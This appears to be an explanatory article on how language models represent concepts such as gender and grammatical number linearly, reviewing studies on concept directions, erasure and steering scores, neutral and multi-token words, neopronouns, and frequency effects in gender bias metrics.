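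Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the "animal" direction. If *dog* had a larger one than *cat*, steering towards animals would also make *dog* more likely relative to *cat*. All other words must also share a single value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The difference between the two values determines the length of the concept's vector, whereas the earlier theory gave only a direction.

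For gender, this would mean that *queen*, *woman* and *her* all receive the same push and *king* and *friend* receive none. The pair-based direction does not do this in LLaMA-2. After the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", *her* ranks above *woman* at strength 0.2 but below it at 0.3, so the two words cannot have received equal pushes.

The extended theory also predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and found the predicted pattern. The method still requires single-token words, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" among baseball players, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

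### Does the inner product make everything perpendicular?

Using the inverse covariance amounts to *whitening*, or rescaling the space so that the output vectors spread equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost any two concepts nearly perpendicular, even meaningless ones. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but still enough for most directions to be almost perpendicular by chance.

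The critique repeated the tests on Gemma with other words. Words for joy appeared unrelated to words for sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words, such as *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, gave the same pattern as animals, and so did untrained output vectors. The critique also objects that *king* and *queen* can stand for more than one concept, since both are also playing cards, as they are in one of the 15 prompts.

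Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied on the forum LessWrong that the critique had plotted joy without estimating a vector for it. With the critique's word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from perpendicular. But Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and added some. In one, Park shuffled the output vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning. The hierarchies still came out perpendicular, because the words used to estimate "mammal" were also among those used for "animal". When Park estimated the two from separate words, only the real vectors kept the pattern.

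This is a good answer for hierarchies but an incomplete one for the original 27 concepts, whose overlaps may also come partly from shared words. For example, *accept* is the starting point for both *accepts* and *accepted*, so the two directions would overlap even if the vectors were random. The leave-one-out result is harder to explain this way, because random vectors would fail that test. The evidence that gender has a common direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that the causal inner product is the right way to measure angles.

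Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the inner product by trying to predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another, using 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening before aligning the two languages beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time. A control that assigned the same variances to random directions did so 51.0% of the time, so the particular directions in the covariance matrix made no detectable difference.

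Their other results fit the theory better. In the four models they checked, the differences between paired words tended to lie along directions in which the output vectors vary a lot. In all 17 models, concept directions computed from the final layer's activations tended to lie along directions in which the output vectors vary little. This contrast is expected from the formula v = Cov(u)⁻¹ g, which shrinks the high-variance parts of g and enlarges the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, adding only the high-variance part of a concept's vector raised perplexity by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B.

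*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead derives the hierarchical patterns from how often words appear near one another. It finds the patterns in word2vec as well as in language models, and concludes that they need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

Lee and colleagues object to how researchers usually state the hypothesis. No counterexample can refute the claim that *some* concepts are linear, so they propose that each claim name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. Park, Choe and Veitch's result for gender largely meets this standard, but only for the output layer, because their theorems depend on the softmax that follows it. Researchers usually find the clearest linear structure, and steer models most effectively, in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

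## Verbal number and French grammatical gender compared

Guerner, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, applied one method to grammatical number in English verbs (*walks* or *walk*) and grammatical gender in French adjectives (*français* or *française*). Both concepts have two values, and the preceding text usually determines which one is correct. Changing one component of the context vector controlled the verb's number but not the adjective's gender. They also measured how much of a concept still shows in the model's word probabilities after erasure, which a linear probe can miss.

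### Gender as agreement between words

Every French noun is masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives have to match it. A white table is *une table blanche* because *table* is feminine. *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Schröter and Basirat, 2025) gives examples in which a noun's gender has little to do with its meaning. The German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter, and the word for "sun" is masculine in French but feminine in German.

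Guerner and colleagues used adjective pairs such as *absolu*/*absolue* and *annuel*/*annuelle* ("annual"), which mostly describe things, so their French result can show only a limited amount about the gender of people. A method that fails to turn *annuel* into *annuelle* might still turn *king* into *queen*. Successful changes would also have different effects, because changing *blanche* to *blanc* after *table* produces a grammatical error without changing the meaning, whereas changing *queen* to *king* produces a different statement.

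Grammatical gender and the gender of people overlap inside models. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) computed a grammatical gender direction from French nouns for inanimate things. Removing it also shrank the gap between the masculine and feminine forms of occupations, such as *acteur* and *actrice*, by 22% to 24%. *Beyond Content* (2025) reports that masculine forms in five languages, including French, raised the share of men in generated images by an average of 51 percentage points compared with English prompts.

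### Information in the model's own word choices

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can score well by reading information that has no influence on the model's output. Their scores also depend on the classifier. Schröter and Basirat, for instance, train a logistic regression on vectors from the multilingual model mBERT and calculate how much it reduces uncertainty about a noun's gender.

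Guerner and colleagues take their statistics from the language model itself. Imagine that the model writes a very large number of texts. At each position, the experimenter records the context vector c and the word that the model writes next, then looks up the word's value in a list (*walks* is singular, *walk* is plural). The frequencies of these records give a joint probability for every combination of value and vector. The information that the vectors carry about the concept is

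I(value; c) = sum over all values and vectors of p(value, c) · log [p(value, c) / (p(value) p(c))]

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about whether the value is singular or plural. It is zero if the vector makes no difference to the chances of each. If the two values are equally likely, it can reach one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

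The word list is the only outside input to this measure. The researchers compiled it by running an automatic grammatical tagger over Wikipedia. Text sampled directly from the models was often too poor to show which value was correct, so they also used natural text and samples restricted to the more likely words. They calculated information about the concept only for positions where the next word had one of the two values.

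Because the measure uses the model's own softmax, it would also detect information that the softmax can still recover after linear erasure.

### How *walk* and *go* mislead the search

Even this measure can give the wrong answer when the concept is correlated with something else. Guerner and colleagues give the example of a language in which the lemma *walk* (the verb regardless of its ending) occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the context vector has separate components for number and lemma. Because the lemma determines the number, the lemma component carries 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as the number component does.

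A method meant to remove every trace of number from this model will also remove the lemma, leaving the model unable to choose between *walk* and *go*. Steering from singular to plural can change the lemma too. Suppose the first entry of each vector represents number and the second represents the lemma, with (1, 1) for plural *walk* and (−1, −1) for singular *go*. The average plural and singular vectors then differ along (1, 1), so moving far enough in that direction turns *goes* into *walk*, whereas changing only the number would give *go*.

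To correct for this, Guerner and colleagues treat the two components as independent. Write c∥ for the component along the concept direction and c⊥ for the rest of the vector. They replace the joint distribution of the components with

q(c∥, c⊥) = p(c∥) · p(c⊥)

In the toy language, this spreads the probability over all four combinations:

| Lemma | Number | Original probability | Probability with independent components |
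|---|---|---|---|
| walk | plural | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| walk | singular | 0 | 0.21 |
| go | plural | 0 | 0.21 |
| go | singular | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The plural now has a probability of 0.3 for every lemma, so the lemma component carries no information about number. The measure correctly shows that removing the number component alone is enough.

For a real model, the researchers measure the information in c⊥ alone by keeping c⊥ from one text, adding the c∥ of many other texts in turn, running each sum through the softmax and averaging the word probabilities. If *walk* still has a higher average probability than *walks* after "The kids", some information about number lies outside the concept direction. They call this measure counterfactual because the combined vectors need not correspond to any text.

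Independence corrects the measurement but not the choice of direction. The direction came from LEACE, which uses averages over ordinary text and can therefore pick up a correlated lemma or topic. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers did not search for the direction with the best counterfactual scores, leaving that to future work.

### Four criteria for a concept direction

A perfect direction would satisfy four criteria:

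- *Erasure*: the rest of the vector reveals nothing about the concept's value.
- *Encapsulation*: the component along the direction reveals as much about the value as the whole vector does.
- *Containment*: the component along the direction reveals nothing else about the next word. It may favour plural verbs, for example, but not *eat* over *walk*.
- *Stability*: the rest of the vector still reveals as much as the whole vector about which word comes next among those with the same value.

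Containment and stability use I(word; c | value), the information about the next word that remains once the word's value is known. Guerner and colleagues score each criterion as a ratio, where 1 is perfect. The subscript q marks information calculated with independent components.

| Criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I_q(value; c⊥) / I(value; c) |
| Encapsulation | I_q(value; c∥) / I(value; c) |
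| Containment | 1 − I_q(word; c∥ given value) / I(word; c given value) |
| Stability | I_q(word; c⊥ given value) / I(word; c given value) |

Neither erasure nor stability is enough as a criterion on its own, because deleting the whole vector would give perfect erasure and no stability, and deleting nothing would do the reverse.

### The scores for number and gender

The English experiments used GPT-2 large and LLaMA-2, with sentences from Wikipedia in which a singular or plural verb agrees with its subject. The French experiment used a small GPT-2 trained on French, with sentences from three treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated text).

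| Measure | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, LLaMA-2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information about the concept | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Erasure, without assuming independence | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The differences in erasure and encapsulation between French and English are about 0.2, several times the variation between repeated runs (0.03 to 0.05). In the English models, the number direction alone carried more than half of the information about number, and the rest of the vector carried less than a quarter. In the French model, the gender direction the method found does matter, carrying 34% of the information about gender, but the rest of the vector carried 43%.

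The French direction did little damage to other information. Its containment score is the best of the three, though the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. French vectors carried about twice as much information about the next word (2.02, compared with 1.02 for GPT-2 large), so the same leakage is a smaller share of the total. The absolute leakage was about the same in the two GPT-2 models. LLaMA-2's stability of 1.05 can exceed 1 because the two parts of the ratio use different distributions, with independent components only in the numerator.

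Assuming independence raised the erasure score by 0.09 in GPT-2 large, 0.01 in LLaMA-2 and 0.08 in the French GPT-2 model. Correlation between the two components therefore made erasure look worse than it was. The effect was about the same size in the two GPT-2 models, so it doesn't explain the difference between number and gender.

### Setting the value

To control a word's number, Guerner and colleagues keep c⊥ and replace c∥ with components from texts that had the requested value:

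P(word | c⊥, plural) = average of P(word | c⊥ + g∥) over context vectors g that preceded plural verbs

The theory behind this step treats the concept as a hidden variable that the model sets before choosing the word. In a real model, the text alone determines the context vector, but the researchers consider this difference minor. They prove that all four criteria hold perfectly in their idealised model. Scores well below 1 show that the real models, or the directions found for them, fall short of that ideal.

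The test asks a model to choose between two forms of the same word, such as *walk* and *walks*. When the researchers set the number component in GPT-2 large, the model chose the requested form almost as accurately as it had originally chosen the correct one. When they set the gender component in the French model, accuracy was lower than after erasure.

The earlier version of the paper, which used R-LACE instead of LEACE, breaks the results down by value. After erasure, GPT-2 large almost always preferred the singular, so its accuracy on plural verbs was close to zero. Setting the component to plural restored that accuracy to more than 90%, as high as before erasure. In the French model, erasure mainly lowered accuracy on the feminine. Setting the component to feminine made no significant difference, and setting it to masculine lowered accuracy further.

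Some of this follows from the arithmetic of the output layer. Let v be the concept direction, with length one, and t the size of the component along it. The log-odds of the plural form are then

log [P(walk) / P(walks)] = c⊥ · (u(walk) − u(walks)) + t · v · (u(walk) − u(walks))

Setting the value changes only the second term, so that term has to outweigh the first term's contribution. In French, the first term still contains much information about gender, which can keep the adjective in its original form.

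The formula could also explain how masculine accuracy fell below its level after erasure. Erasure by projection sets t to zero, which may not be halfway between the two values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that t averages 2 before masculine adjectives and 5 before feminine ones. Zero is then further in the masculine direction than the masculine average, so resetting t to 2 makes masculine forms less likely than they were after erasure. But the position of zero cannot fully explain the results, because setting t to the feminine average should then make feminine forms much more likely, and in the French model it did not.

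### A weaker model or a different encoding

Guerner and colleagues attribute the French result to a weaker model. In the earlier version of their paper, they point to the quality and amount of training data. In the current version, they note that smaller English GPT-2 models also did worse than GPT-2 large. The English comparison is the best evidence for this explanation because it changes the model but keeps the concept the same.

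A small model can encode number in a form that researchers can manipulate. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied Pythia-70M, an English model with about 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", they gave a plural noun the feature value of its singular counterpart. Changing one feature in the input vector moved the model's preference 64% of the way from plural to singular verbs.

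The same experiments suggest how model size could matter. For this type of sentence, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight features in Pythia's input vectors with a substantial effect on the verb, compared with three in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. If small models spread a concept over more directions, a method that looks for only one direction will capture less of the concept in those models. The counts are only suggestive, because the researchers believe many of their features are partly redundant.

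Their results also show that the two values of number need not be symmetrical. Nearly all the features they found marked plural nouns, and singular was the default when those features were absent. In Pythia, the reverse change, from singular to plural, moved the preference by only 21%. This asymmetry fits GPT-2 large's preference for the singular after erasure.

The alternative explanation is that models encode gender itself differently. An English noun can usually be singular or plural, so the same noun appears in training text with both values. In French, however, *table* is always feminine. The noun's identity therefore determines its gender, as the lemma determines number in the language of *walk* and *go*. A French model could store the gender of thousands of nouns with its other information about them, without relying much on a common direction. That would explain why so much information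 about gender remained in c⊥, but not the smaller English models' results.

The information scores slightly support the second explanation. The French model's vectors carried almost as much information about gender (0.46) as GPT-2 large's did about number (0.50), so the French model's choice of gender was not especially uncertain. But the score measures how strongly the vector determines the model's choice of gender, so a weak model can score high while choosing the wrong gender.

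Even within one strong model, the quality of the direction can evidently vary a lot from concept to concept. Guerner and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 on sentiment about aspects of restaurants, such as food and noise. Erasure was 0.76 for one aspect and 0.29 for another, well below the score for French gender.

### Grammatical gender in other and larger models

Xiao and Li found a gender direction in French text. They placed nearly 6,000 French nouns in neutral template sentences and took the difference between the average vectors of masculine and feminine nouns. In the three models they tested on French (CamemBERT, mBERT and XLM-R), removing this direction closed 97% to 99% of the gap between the two groups. This is compatible with the French GPT-2 result. The score compares averages along a direction and doesn't test whether gender is still readable elsewhere in the vector. Their vectors also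 represent the noun itself, whereas Guerner and colleagues' represent the text just before an adjective. The experiment also did not make any model produce a different word.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did change the output of larger models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. They then fixed a single feature at an unusually high or low value while the models translated between English, French and German. This often switched the gender, number or tense in the translation and rarely affected the other concepts they checked.

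Gender is therefore controllable in at least some larger models, which makes the weaker-model explanation more plausible. But the evidence is indirect. Guerner and colleagues worked at the output layer, while Brinkmann and colleagues made their change in the middle of the network, where later layers could pass it on to many words. Their example for gender is a switch between masculine and feminine pronouns, which can concern a person's sex rather than a noun's class. They also had to adjust the strength of the change for each language and concept, and some attempts failed or produced nonsense.

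In these models, masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical values. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to words such as French *il* ("he"), which mark both. A French gender direction could therefore also carry some information about number.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring number in the same small French GPT-2. French adjectives mark number as well as gender (*petit* and *petits*, *petite* and *petites*), so the model, the treebanks and the adjectives could stay the same. If number scored about 0.8 for erasure and 0.5 for encapsulation, as it does in English, the weakness of the model could not explain the result for gender. If number scored as low as gender, the model or the small amount of French data would be the more likely cause. Repeating the gender experiment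 at the output layer of a larger model trained on plenty of French would then show whether scale improves control over gender.

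## Words that fit neither value, or both

Guerner and colleagues tested number on verbs such as *walks* and *walk*, where each word has one value and a partner with the other. Most words don't fit this pattern. *Friend* has no gender, *pregnant* has a gender but no partner of the other gender, and *walked* goes with both singular and plural subjects. Steering and erasure change the probabilities of these words too, so every experiment needs a rule for counting them.

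### Neutral words and the midpoint

In the toy vocabulary of *father*, *mother* and *friend*, the output vector of *friend*, (0, 1), lies exactly halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Its logit is therefore the average of the other two logits in every context, and the softmax turns this average into the square root of a product:

P(friend) = √(P(father) · P(mother))

After "He is my", √(0.665 × 0.090) gives 0.245, the probability that the softmax assigned to *friend*. Now let d be the log-odds of *mother* against *father*. Dividing both sides by the pair's total probability gives

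P(friend) / (P(father) + P(mother)) = 1 / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The right side is largest when d is zero, meaning the model favors neither gendered word, and it falls as the model favors either one more strongly.

| Odds of the likelier gendered word against the other | P(friend) as a share of the pair's total |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 7.4 to 1 | 0.32 |
| 55 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 403 to 1 | 0.05 |

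Steering from male to female passes through the undecided point, so *friend* first gains on the pair and then loses again.

English does not work quite like this. Someone can be "my friend" whether or not the text has established their gender, so certainty about gender should not make the word rare. An exact midpoint also has a stranger consequence. The average of two logits is never higher than the larger one, so a word halfway between two others can never be the single most likely word. Neutral words do come first in plenty of contexts, so their output vectors must differ from the midpoint. If r is that difference, then

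P(friend) = √(P(father) · P(mother)) · exp(c · r)

The extra factor can make *friend* more likely in a text about friendship. It can also offset the loss when gender is certain, but only if the contexts that make gender certain have larger components along r. Training may produce these larger components, but the gender direction alone does not.

Some evidence suggests that real neutral words lie between the gendered ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the Google News vectors for word pairs parallel to *she*–*he*, scoring the direction of each difference but not its length. In the toy vocabulary, *friend* − *father* is (1, 0) and *mother* − *father* is (2, 0), so both would score equally well. The search returned *salesperson*–*salesman*, *spokespeople*–*spokesmen* and *childhood*–*boyhood*, each with the neutral word in the place of *she*, and *mommy*–*kid*, with the neutral word in the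 place of *he*. Because the score did not depend on length, the search cannot show whether the neutral words are halfway between the gendered ones.

### Gendered words without a partner

Log-odds compare two words, but *pregnant*, *beard* and *uterus* have no obvious counterpart. Qian and colleagues say this is a weakness of every method they compared, including their own. They count every word outside their list of pairs as neutral, so their co-occurrence score records a gender bias if a model writes *pregnant* mostly near female words.

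A direction computed from word pairs still applies to unpaired words, because any word's vector has an inner product with it. But searching for partners along that direction gives odd results. After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues' search matched *uterus* with *intestine* and *menopause* with *puberty*. One of ten crowd workers accepted the first pair as an analogy, and two accepted the second.

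Hard debiasing needs a list of gendered words, but not a partner for each one. To make this list, Bolukbasi and colleagues went through the 26,377 words in their main vocabulary and picked those whose dictionary definition contained any of 14 words, such as *female*, *man* or *wife*. They then removed unsuitable words by hand, such as *mating*, which was picked only because its definition mentions a male and a female, and *vest*, whose definition mentions men although anyone can wear one. They treated doubtful words as neutral.

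The remaining 218 words include *beard* and *uterus*, but also *deer* and *lion*. *Pregnant* is not on the list, so hard debiasing would make it as close to *he* as to *she*. The researchers say the choice of words is subjective and recommend adapting it to the application.

The full set of Google News vectors has three million entries, too many to check by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hand-made labels and ran it on the remaining entries, which brought the list of gendered words to 6,449. The classifier was more than 99% accurate in cross-validation, but marking every word as neutral would also be more than 99% accurate, because only 0.8% of the labelled words are gendered.

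The F-score, which was 0.63, is more informative. It combines the share of flagged words that are gendered with the share of gendered words that the classifier finds. If those two shares were equal, more than a third of the flagged words would be flagged wrongly. A reweighted version of the classifier was right about 95% of the time when gendered and neutral words counted equally. But there are 120 neutral words for each gendered one, so a 5% error rate would still flag about six neutral words for every gendered word found.

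### Words gendered by association

*Nurse* has no gender by definition, but its word2vec vector leans female because word2vec uses all of a word's surroundings, and *nurse* shares more of these with female words. Counting only the phrases *male nurse* and *female nurse* would classify *nurse* as male. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent, since writers tend to leave out what readers already assume.

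A language model can learn to associate *nurse* with women by predicting words. If *nurse* follows texts about women more often than texts about men, training raises the inner product of its output vector with the context vectors of the texts about women. The output vector then has a component along any direction in which the two kinds of text differ. Projection onto the gender direction cannot distinguish this component from the one that *queen* has by definition, so hard debiasing needs a list of words that are gendered by definition. Even after hard debiasing removes the component from *nurse*, the word's nearest neighbours still include other words stereotyped as female.

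A single word can also be gendered by definition in one sense and only by association in another. "Nursing" is neutral when it means the profession, but usually refers to women when it means feeding a baby. Whoever makes the list has to choose one label for both senses.

### Pairs with uneven senses

*Man* can mean a male person or people in general, and it can also be an exclamation or a verb, as in "man the station". *Woman* has fewer such uses. Because a single vector represents all of a word's senses, the difference between the vectors for *woman* and *man* reflects more than gender.

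Suppose a word's vector is the average of the vectors for its uses. In an invented example, let *woman* be (1, 0), and let *man* be (−1, 0) in its male sense and (0, 2) in its other senses, which make up a quarter of its uses. The average for *man* is then (−0.75, 0.5), and the step from *man* to *woman* is (1.75, −0.5), about 16 degrees away from a pure gender step. A pair with different side meanings would deviate in another direction, so the two steps would not be parallel.

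Bolukbasi and colleagues give two further reasons why real pairs are not parallel. First, different pairs have different associations. For example, *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and the difference is smaller for other pairs. Second, the word counts in any finite text contain random variation.

Averaging the differences between many pairs of words reduces deviations that vary from pair to pair, but not a deviation that most pairs share. In English, the male word is often also the general one. The hand-made list of gendered words includes *actress*, *waitress* and *heroine* but not *actor*, *waiter* or *hero*. If many pairs have this asymmetry, the average difference points partly from general words to specific ones, as well as from male to female.

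### Forms that take either value

*Walked* can be singular or plural depending on its subject, and the French adjective *marron* ("brown") has the same form in the masculine and the feminine. Guerner and colleagues let a word's value depend on its context in their theory, but for their experiments they simplified this to fixed lists of matching pairs, which leave out words like these.

The midpoint formula suits these forms badly. *Walked* should be as natural after "The kids", where the number is clear, as after "You", where it isn't. If its output vector were the midpoint of *walk* and *walks* plus a fixed step for the past tense, *walked* would become less likely relative to the correct present form as the number became clearer, even if the preference for the past tense stayed the same. To avoid this, the model would have to favor the past tense more strongly whenever the number was clear.

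First names also vary in how strongly they indicate gender. Tang, Ding and colleagues (*Do They Understand Them?*, 2025) tested whether a name overrides a pronoun. They gave five chat models short texts such as "Abigail was very outgoing. She likes swimming" and asked them to judge from the pronouns whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. When the pronoun was male and the name unisex, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" 99.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 100%. When the name was female instead, these figures fell to 41.7% and 52.8%. GPT-4o stayed above 96% in both cases.

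The pronoun thus determined the result when the name was unisex, as it should with a neutral word, while a gendered name could outweigh the pronoun. But the boundary between the two types of name is not sharp. Tang and colleagues use *Alex* as a male name in one example and as a unisex name in another.

### Words made of several tokens

Rare words raise a different problem, because a model usually splits them. Some people use *neopronouns* such as *xe* instead of *he*, *she* or *they*. The tokeniser of the Pythia models splits *xem*, a form of *xe*, into *x* and *em*.

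To write *xem*, the model has to choose *x* and then, with a new context vector, *em*. If c₁ is the context vector before the word and c₂ the one after *x*, the log-odds against *him* are

log [P(xem) / P(him)] = c₁ · (u(x) − u(him)) + log P(em | c₂)

The softmax divisor cancels in the log-odds between two single tokens, but here it remains in the last term, which depends on the whole vocabulary and on a second context vector. No fixed difference between output vectors therefore determines these log-odds. The output vector of *x* is also shared by every other word that starts with that token, so changing it to make *xem* more likely would make those words more likely too.

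For words split into several tokens, Guerner and colleagues change the context vector only for the first token. They then let the model compute the remaining tokens normally and add up the log-probabilities. This gives every word a probability, but the intervention misses any information about the concept that appears only in later tokens.

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of a concept direction to words made of several tokens. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary database are single tokens in most language models, though the share in ordinary text is much higher because common words tend to be single tokens. They represent a word as a *frame*, an ordered list of the output vectors of its tokens. The order matters because different words can contain the same tokens. Gemma 2 splits *admit* into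 *ad* and *mit*, and the Spanish *mitad* ("half") into *mit* and *ad*, so averaging the token vectors would make the two words identical.

To compare two frames, the researchers match tokens by position. For frames with columns a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the similarity is

ρ = (a₁ᵀ M b₁ + a₂ᵀ M b₂ + …) / √(k₁ k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tokens, M is the inverse covariance matrix from Park, Choe and Veitch's work, and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. A concept such as "female" is the frame that best fits all the words that share it. During generation, the program considers several likely continuations and keeps the one most similar to the chosen concept. The researchers used this on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3, where it also brought out gender and language biases.

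The method covers far more words than single-token pairs do, but matching tokens by position can ignore part of a word. LLaMA-2, for example, splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so a comparison with the single token *queen* uses only *prin* and leaves out the syllable that marks the word as female.

### How models handle neopronouns

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models of up to 70 billion parameters in German, where nouns, articles and pronouns all mark gender. The models had to choose among *er* ("he"), *sie* ("she") and the neopronouns *xier* and *en*. In sentences about a male or female vet, they almost always chose the matching pronoun, even without further context. With a gender-neutral noun such as *Tierarzt\*in*, either neopronoun counted as correct, but the models almost never chose one. They could reproduce a neopronoun once an earlier sentence had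 used it.

The researchers then inserted up to five sentences about another person who used a different pronoun. Across all the tests with an introduction, average accuracy was 67% for *er*, 63% for *sie*, 67% for *xier* and 23% for *en*. Most errors repeated the other person's pronoun.

Tokenisation alone doesn't easily explain the gap between *xier* and *en*, since the two-letter *en* is less likely to be split. The scoring may have contributed, because Mewes and colleagues averaged probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, which can favour a word whose later pieces are easy to predict from its first. *En* is also a common letter sequence with other uses, so its vector doesn't represent only the pronoun.

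In English, some chat models had become much better by 2025. Tang and colleagues stated a person's full set of pronouns and asked the model to fill a gap with the right form. The table shows accuracy without examples and, after the arrow, with a few examples in the prompt.

| Model | *he* | *they* | *xe* | *vi* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% → 93.3% | 98.2% → 99.4% | 96.1% → 98.8% | 95.3% → 98.0% |
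| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% → 86.4% | 99.1% → 96.3% | 100% → 100% | 92.9% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% → 80.3% | 94.2% → 98.4% | 71.5% → 97.7% | 66.4% → 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% → 77.9% | 24.0% → 99.7% | 46.5% → 92.6% | 1.2% → 85.8% |

Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 did badly even on *he*, so it probably wasn't doing the intended task. The models in the original benchmark, *MISGENDERED* (2023), averaged 7.6% on neopronouns and 31.0% on *they*, also without examples.

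The declaration lists every form, so a model can succeed by copying the right one, but writing freely is harder. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) prompted models with sentences that contained neopronouns, and nearly all of them, including GPT-2, LLaMA 3, Mistral and Gemma, tended to replace the neopronoun with *he* or *she*. *ProText* left neopronouns out because the models it tested already misgendered many people who use *they*.

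The best evidence that tokenisation causes some of these errors comes from the Pythia models. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, found that the Pythia tokeniser uses an average of 1.87 tokens for each form of a neopronoun and 1.20 for each form of *he* and *she*. In four models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was below 1% for *xe*, compared with 73% to 97% for *he*. The models also had trouble treating *xe* as a pronoun. In at least 85% of cases, they preferred an ungrammatical version of the sentence with a word such as *the* or *these* before *xe*.

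Rare words are usually also split into several tokens. To separate the two effects, Ovalle and colleagues gave each neopronoun form its own token and trained the models further on text that contained it. Accuracy reached 58.4% at best, compared with 14.1% after the same kind of training with the usual tokens. Giving a word its own output vector evidently helps a great deal. But even the best of these models was wrong about two times in five, so the lack of training text must matter too.

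### Frequency and measured gender

A gender bias metric can score common words as male and rarer words as female, whatever the words mean. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) measured bias in GloVe vectors as the difference between a word's similarity to female words and its similarity to male words. The roughly 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, with large effect sizes, and less frequent words leaned female.

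*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested whether common words lean male because they appear more often with male words. It made *he* rarer without changing which words it tended to appear with, and the measured bias of other words changed substantially. With one method, FastText, every word leaned female once *he* was rare enough.

This seems to happen because word vectors also encode frequency. Frequent words end up closer to the more frequent member of a pair, and rare words closer to the rarer one. *He* is usually more common than *she*, so the he–she direction is partly a direction from common words to rare ones. A small difference in gender score between two words of very different frequency therefore means little. It helps to compare words of similar frequency and to choose gendered pairs whose members are about equally common.

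### A third value, and a test on fiction

Guerner and colleagues give number three values: singular, plural and "not applicable", for words such as *consternation*. They leave out the third when they look for the concept direction. If they included it, erasure would seem to succeed in most contexts whatever it removed, because a word without number is by far the most likely there. Leaving it out also keeps number to a single direction, because their method allows one dimension fewer than there are values. They bring words without number back, in samples of 3,000, to check whether erasure causes damage.

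A word can be neither male nor female in several ways. *Consternation* doesn't refer to a person. *Person* does, but doesn't specify gender. *Xe* refers to someone whom neither *he* nor *she* describes correctly. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2026) gives these cases separate labels, for neutral words, non-binary words and words that name no gender.

Their study covers 336 works of science fiction and 700 other novels, mostly from the twentieth century. The researchers removed sentences in which *man* meant humankind, then sampled from the rest. In each sampled sentence, they hid *man*, *woman*, *person* or one of their plurals and had RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, list the five most likely words. Another language model then labelled the answers.

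| Hidden word | Corpus | Male answers | Female answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | general fiction | 41.7% | 8.2% | 27.7% |
| man | science fiction | 39.8% | 9.5% | 30.1% |
| woman | general fiction | 16.8% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| woman | science fiction | 17.2% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| person | general fiction | 14.9% | 7.5% | 52.4% |
| person | science fiction | 11.4% | 5.1% | 57.4% |

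The answer was a male word for a hidden *woman* about twice as often as it was a female word for a hidden *man*. In a sentence by Ursula Le Guin in which women ran the cities and towns, RoBERTa gave *men* a probability of 0.75 as the hidden word. Liu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to training text in which men are the default. The answers for a hidden *person* support this, since they were male about twice as often as female.

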